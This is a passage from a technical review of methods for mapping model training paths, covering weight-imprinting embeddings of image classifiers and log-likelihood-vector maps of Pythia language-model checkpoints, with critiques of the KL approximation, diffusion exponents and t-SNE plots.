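| 10 | 100% | 96% | 0.86 |

Two backbones that separate the classes equally well can therefore differ greatly in progress. Ramesh and colleagues removed a constant term from the original final layers to keep the scores of different tasks on a similar scale, but the length of the features can still vary. In the comparison with conveyance, they describe a progress of 0.25 as more than 60% of the way, so the compared paths end at a progress of around 0.4. The paths could end that far from truth because of errors, low confidence or both.

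The imprinted classifier also uses labels that the network never saw during training. To place a dog network among the 1,000 classes, the method uses labelled images of all of them, including ships and trucks. Even an untrained backbone would probably do better than chance with such a classifier, because images of one class often share colours and textures. The 63% for dogs therefore needs a baseline. The networks trained on random labels could provide one, but Ramesh and colleagues give no number for those networks' progress in the text.

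Another possible problem is that the class averages came from the test images. Ramesh and colleagues write that they computed all mapped models on the test set. If this includes the averages, each test image helped build the classifier that then labelled it. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If each image's features were random noise of length 1, an image would score about 0.14 for its own class, because its own features are part of the average, and typically within 0.02 of zero for any other class. The classifier would label almost every image correctly even though the features contained no information. Real features are far from independent noise, so the effect would be smaller, and smaller still on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class.

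Imprinting may also favour some training methods. Episodic meta-learning trains the backbone to work with a classifier based on class averages, and imprinting later adds nearly the same classifier. A supervised network instead loses the final layer it trained with. Giving both networks a classifier that suits meta-learning could account for part of the similarity between five-class meta-learning and supervised learning.

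*Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) compares later variants of imprinting and confirms that the details matter. The best variant normalises vectors to a fixed length and represents each class with several vectors instead of a single average. The paper also examines a link with neural collapse, the tendency of features to gather tightly around their class averages when training brings the loss close to zero. A single average represents a collapsed class well, but classes outside the training task may not have collapsed, so a single average could understate what the backbone has learned about them.

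All the networks were given the same kind of classifier, so rankings, such as random classes above vertebrates, are probably more reliable than the percentages. Repeating the embedding with trained final layers, adjusted to a common level of confidence, would test this.

Krishnagopal avoids the added classifier by measuring hidden features directly. In an October 2026 experiment, small networks with the same design saw the same rendered shapes, but each learned to classify either scale, horizontal position or vertical position. The property each network had to predict accounted for 100%, 72% and 73% of its features' sensitivity, respectively. The training target therefore shapes the representation even when no new classifier is involved. But this approach describes features in each network's own coordinates, so it can't place separately trained networks in one space as imprinting does.

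Language poses a different difficulty because there are too many possible outputs to list. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that a model predicting the next five words has about 10²⁰ possible outputs at each position, and conclude that applying their method to text would require new ideas.

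## Language-model checkpoints compared by log-likelihood

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Comparing models only on their next-token predictions avoids dealing with the huge number of possible sequences, but models with different vocabularies assign probabilities to different sets of tokens. For example, one model may treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it into three.

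Any language model can assign a probability to a fixed text, equal to the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. The logarithm of that probability is the text's log-likelihood. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) scores each model on the same 10,000 texts and uses the list of 10,000 log-likelihoods as the model's position. The texts are at most 1,024 bytes long, 972 on average, and come from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, research papers, code and other writing.

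### From log-likelihoods to distances

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each text. Oyama and colleagues double-centre it, first subtracting each row's mean and then each column's. Suppose model A scores −600, −700 and −800 on three texts, and model B scores −610, −730 and −790. Subtracting the row means leaves 100, 0 and −100 for A, and 100, −20 and −80 for B. The rows now differ by 0, 20 and −20. Subtracting the column means changes both rows by the same amounts, so these differences stay the same.

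With q for a model's centred row and N for the number of texts, the main result is

‖q_i − q_j‖² / N ≈ 2 KL(p_i‖p_j)

In the example, the left side is 800/3, so the estimated KL divergence is 133 per text, or about 0.2 bits per byte for texts of average length. The distances are Euclidean, so ordinary PCA applies and no time-like axes appear.

A short derivation explains why a variance can estimate a KL divergence. Let r be the log-likelihood of a text under model i minus its log-likelihood under model j. KL(p_i‖p_j) is the mean of r over texts drawn from model i. Over those same texts, the mean of e^(−r) is exactly 1, because model j's probabilities add up to 1. If r is small, e^(−r) is close to 1 − r + r²/2, and so

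mean of r ≈ ½ × mean of r²

The mean of r is therefore much smaller than r itself, so its square is negligible and the mean of r² is almost equal to the variance of r. If both models are also close to the distribution of the real texts, the variance over real texts is nearly the same. Oyama and colleagues instead prove the result by placing all the models in one exponential family.

Half the variance of the difference in log-likelihood approximates the KL divergence well for coins with probabilities of heads of 0.5 and 0.6 when the real data come from a fair coin. Half the variance is 0.0206, and the KL divergence is 0.0204 or 0.0201, depending on the direction. For coins with probabilities 0.9 and 0.99, the KL divergence is 0.144 or 0.071, but half the variance is 0.719 if the real coin is fair and 0.028 if its probability of heads is 0.99. The estimate equals half the squared difference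 in log-odds, multiplied by p₀(1 − p₀) for the real coin, so it uses the Fisher metric at the data distribution regardless of where the models lie.

The method also uses only the probabilities of texts in the probe set. If two models divide the remaining probability differently among words that never appear, their vectors will not reflect the difference. The equivalent for CIFAR-10 would be to record the probability of each image's correct class and discard the other nine. As texts are added, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

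### Long texts strain the approximation

For whole texts, r is rarely small. Two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed typically have an estimated divergence of around 0.12 bits per byte, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 for r. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text then typically varies by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The formula can still work if r is the sum of many small, uncorrelated contributions from individual tokens, because both the variance and the KL divergence then add over tokens. It fails when one model is consistently better on one kind of text. Suppose model A matches the real distribution exactly. On half of the texts, such as those with code, it uses 0.1 fewer bits per byte than model B, and on the rest the two models use the same number of bits. The true KL divergence is then 0.05 bits per byte. The difference between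 the two kinds of text alone adds 0.84 bits per byte to the estimate, and doubling the length of the texts would double this amount.

The published checks do not rule out such errors. For one pair of models, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, Oyama and colleagues computed exact KL divergences token by token, which correlated at 0.89 with distances between token-level vectors. For 287 models with a common tokeniser, the text-level distances correlated at 0.90 with a proxy built from the same kind of token-level vectors. The proxy subtracts each model's average within every text, which removes any consistent advantage the model has on that text. A correlation also doesn't test whether the estimates are the right size.

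The distances are more convincing as a relative scale. Among 1,018 models, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama 3 8B have Llama 3 in their names. A regression on the vectors predicted average benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.98, although closely related models could appear in both the training and test data. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extends the method to the probability of a response given a prompt, again for finished models.

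### Pythia's training runs

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies the method to training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The study covers five model sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and seven additional random seeds for the smallest size only. A seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Kishino and colleagues excluded two other seeds whose training loss jumped suddenly, one faulty checkpoint, and the 300 texts whose scores changed most erratically.

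| Comparison | Median estimated KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Pythia, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds, end of training | 0.12 |
| Pythia, different sizes, end of training | 0.48 |
| Other models, before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Other models, before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
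| Random pairs of models | 2.2 |

After the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differ by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte. Later in training, they differ by about 0.01 to 0.05. Pythia's learning rate also declines after warm-up, so smaller changes do not by themselves show that the models have converged.

At the end of training, models of different sizes differ by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. From smallest to largest, the estimated differences between adjacent sizes are 0.28, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.21. These behave like squared lengths, so the smallest and largest models would differ by the sum, 0.85, if each increase in size moved the model perpendicular to all the earlier moves. They would differ by 3.4 if all the moves followed one straight line. The actual difference is 1.7, so successive increases in size change the predictions in partly the same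 direction.

The figure for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, is another reason not to take the scale literally. Storing weights in 8 bits appears to change a model almost four times as much as a new random seed, and using 4 bits raises the median only slightly, to 0.49. Within a family of models, quantisation also shifts the vectors in nearly the same direction. Long texts exaggerate this kind of shared shift, which favours some texts over others.

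### Diffusion exponents

To compare movement in weight space with movement in predictions, Kishino and colleagues chose a starting checkpoint at step t₀ and measured how the squared distance from it grew:

squared distance ∝ |t − t₀|^c

The diffusion exponent c is 2 for steady movement in a straight line and 1 for an ordinary random walk. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponents were as follows.

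| Pythia size | Weights | Log-likelihood vectors | Path dimension of the predictions, 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 | 10 |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 8 |
| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 6 |

The squared distance after 10,000 steps is ten times that after 1,000 steps when c = 1, but only 1.6 times when c = 0.2. The weights therefore keep drifting while the predictions stay in a narrow region. Taking exponentials of the centred log-likelihoods changed the exponents by at most 0.01, so the logarithm does not explain the slow growth.

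The fractal dimension of the path describes how fast the number of balls needed to cover it grows as their radius ε shrinks. In time τ, the model moves a distance proportional to τ^(c/2), so it leaves a ball of radius ε after a time proportional to ε^(2/c). The number of balls therefore grows as ε^(−2/c), which gives a dimension of 2/c. This is 1 for a smooth curve, 2 for a random walk and 10 for c = 0.2. Kishino and colleagues use this formula as an interpretation based on fractional Brownian motion, a family of random paths with adjustable roughness, and do not claim that training follows such a process.

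A simpler process can produce the same exponent. Suppose each checkpoint fluctuates independently around a slowly drifting position. The fluctuations contribute 1 unit to the squared distance between any two checkpoints, and the drift adds 0.07 units per 1,000 steps. The squared distance then rises from 1.07 after 1,000 steps to 1.70 after 10,000, the same ratio as for c = 0.2. With about ten checkpoints per fit, this process is difficult to distinguish from a true power law.

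The dimension of 10 also cannot describe the path at very small scales, because a network's log-likelihoods change smoothly with its weights, and a smooth map cannot raise the fractal dimension of a path. If the weights trace a path of dimension 2, the path of the predictions has a dimension of at most 2. Kishino and colleagues suggest that the map folds the path, because many weight settings give the same predictions, for instance after a swap of hidden units. They also consider that the weights may drift in directions that barely affect the predictions, which seems more likely because swapped settings are usually far apart in weight space.

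### A rough path can still need few axes

Fractal dimension describes how a path's displacement grows with time over a chosen range of scales. The number of InPCA axes a path needs depends on how its largest distances are spread across directions. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, but it needs a hundred axes if it turns through a hundred perpendicular directions. A random walk has a fractal dimension of 2, yet three axes account for 83% of its variance.

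A path of dimension 10 must occupy a space of at least ten dimensions, but it may extend only slightly along most of them. During warm-up, successive saved Pythia checkpoints mostly differ by more than 10 bits per byte. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, a typical model moves only about 0.02 bits per byte from its position at step 120,000. An embedding of the whole run would hardly show this late movement, however rough it is. The path dimension is therefore not evidence for or against a low-dimensional manifold like the one Mao and colleagues reported for image classifiers.

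### Two pictures of the same runs

The main plots in Kishino and colleagues' paper use t-SNE and show models of different sizes as separate trajectories. Because t-SNE mainly preserves close neighbours, the gaps between those trajectories do not measure how far apart the models are, so they cannot show whether the models share a manifold. Some of the visible structure also comes from t-SNE itself. Trajectories that appear to jump in two dimensions become continuous in three, and the late path of the 2.8B model forms a spiral whose period changes with t-SNE's perplexity setting.

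When PCA is applied to all five sizes together, by contrast, the trajectories overlap on the leading components and separate on later ones, which look more like noise. This is the study's closest result to a shared manifold, but it is weak evidence for one because all the models start with nearly uniform predictions and learn from the same kind of data. Shared endpoints alone could make the leading components overlap.

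The models are also less varied than the CIFAR-10 classifiers because every Pythia model is a transformer with much the same design. A stronger test would measure the distance between runs at equal progress and compare it with each run's distance from a reference path.

### Different seeds converge, diverge and partly reconverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measure distances between runs without relying on the variance approximation. They compare Pythia models that share a tokeniser, so they can compute the KL divergence between complete next-token distributions. The study uses five seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and averages over 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. It finds four phases:

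- Until about step 16, all predictions are nearly uniform, and the distance between seeds hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds quickly become more similar as they learn how common each token is, while mostly ignoring context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move apart as they begin to use context.
- After about step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more similar again. The smallest models do not, and finish about as far apart as they began.

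The training loss falls throughout, so the models get closer to the real text distribution even while they move away from one another. In the CIFAR-10 runs, by contrast, the median tube width stayed at about 0.05 during training. But the two results use different distances, and Fehlauer and colleagues match models by training step instead of progress. Predictions change rapidly between steps 256 and 2,000, so small differences in speed could account for part of the divergence. Much of this phase also falls within the learning-rate warm-up, which the researchers acknowledge may affect the pattern.

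Individual words differ widely from the average. Seeds agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they end training further apart than they started. A similar pattern of phases appears when the models choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The later phases also appear in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, but its saved checkpoints are too sparse to show the early ones.

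The additional Pythia seeds come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained 45 new models for *PolyPythias* and concluded that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. One exception is seed 3 at 410M, which Kishino and colleagues excluded because of its loss spikes. Fehlauer and colleagues included it, which may have increased their distances for that size.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. UMAP plots of the susceptibilities have a similar overall shape for all four seeds, though one feature develops differently in two of them. This suggests some similarity in internal development, but the plots do not measure distances between the models' predictions.

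### No direct test of a shared manifold

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tests whether differently configured language models train along a shared low-dimensional manifold. It also found no InPCA, Hellinger or exact-KL embedding of many language models' training runs. The nearest studies are *Density estimation with LLMs*, which applies InPCA to a trained model as its prompt gets longer, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which applies joint PCA to transformers that learn linear regression instead of language.

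Such a test is feasible for models with a common tokeniser. A researcher could treat each fixed context as an image and each possible next token as a class. The next-token distributions would then form a product, and the averaged Bhattacharyya distance would apply unchanged. With 4,662 contexts and about 50,000 tokens, the prediction space would have about 230 million dimensions, roughly five times as many as in the ImageNet experiment.

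The main difficulty would be defining progress. An image usually has one correct label, but many words can follow the same context, so even a perfect language model would stay far from a "truth" that assigns probability 1 to the observed token. The predictions of a much stronger model with the same tokeniser could serve as the endpoint instead.
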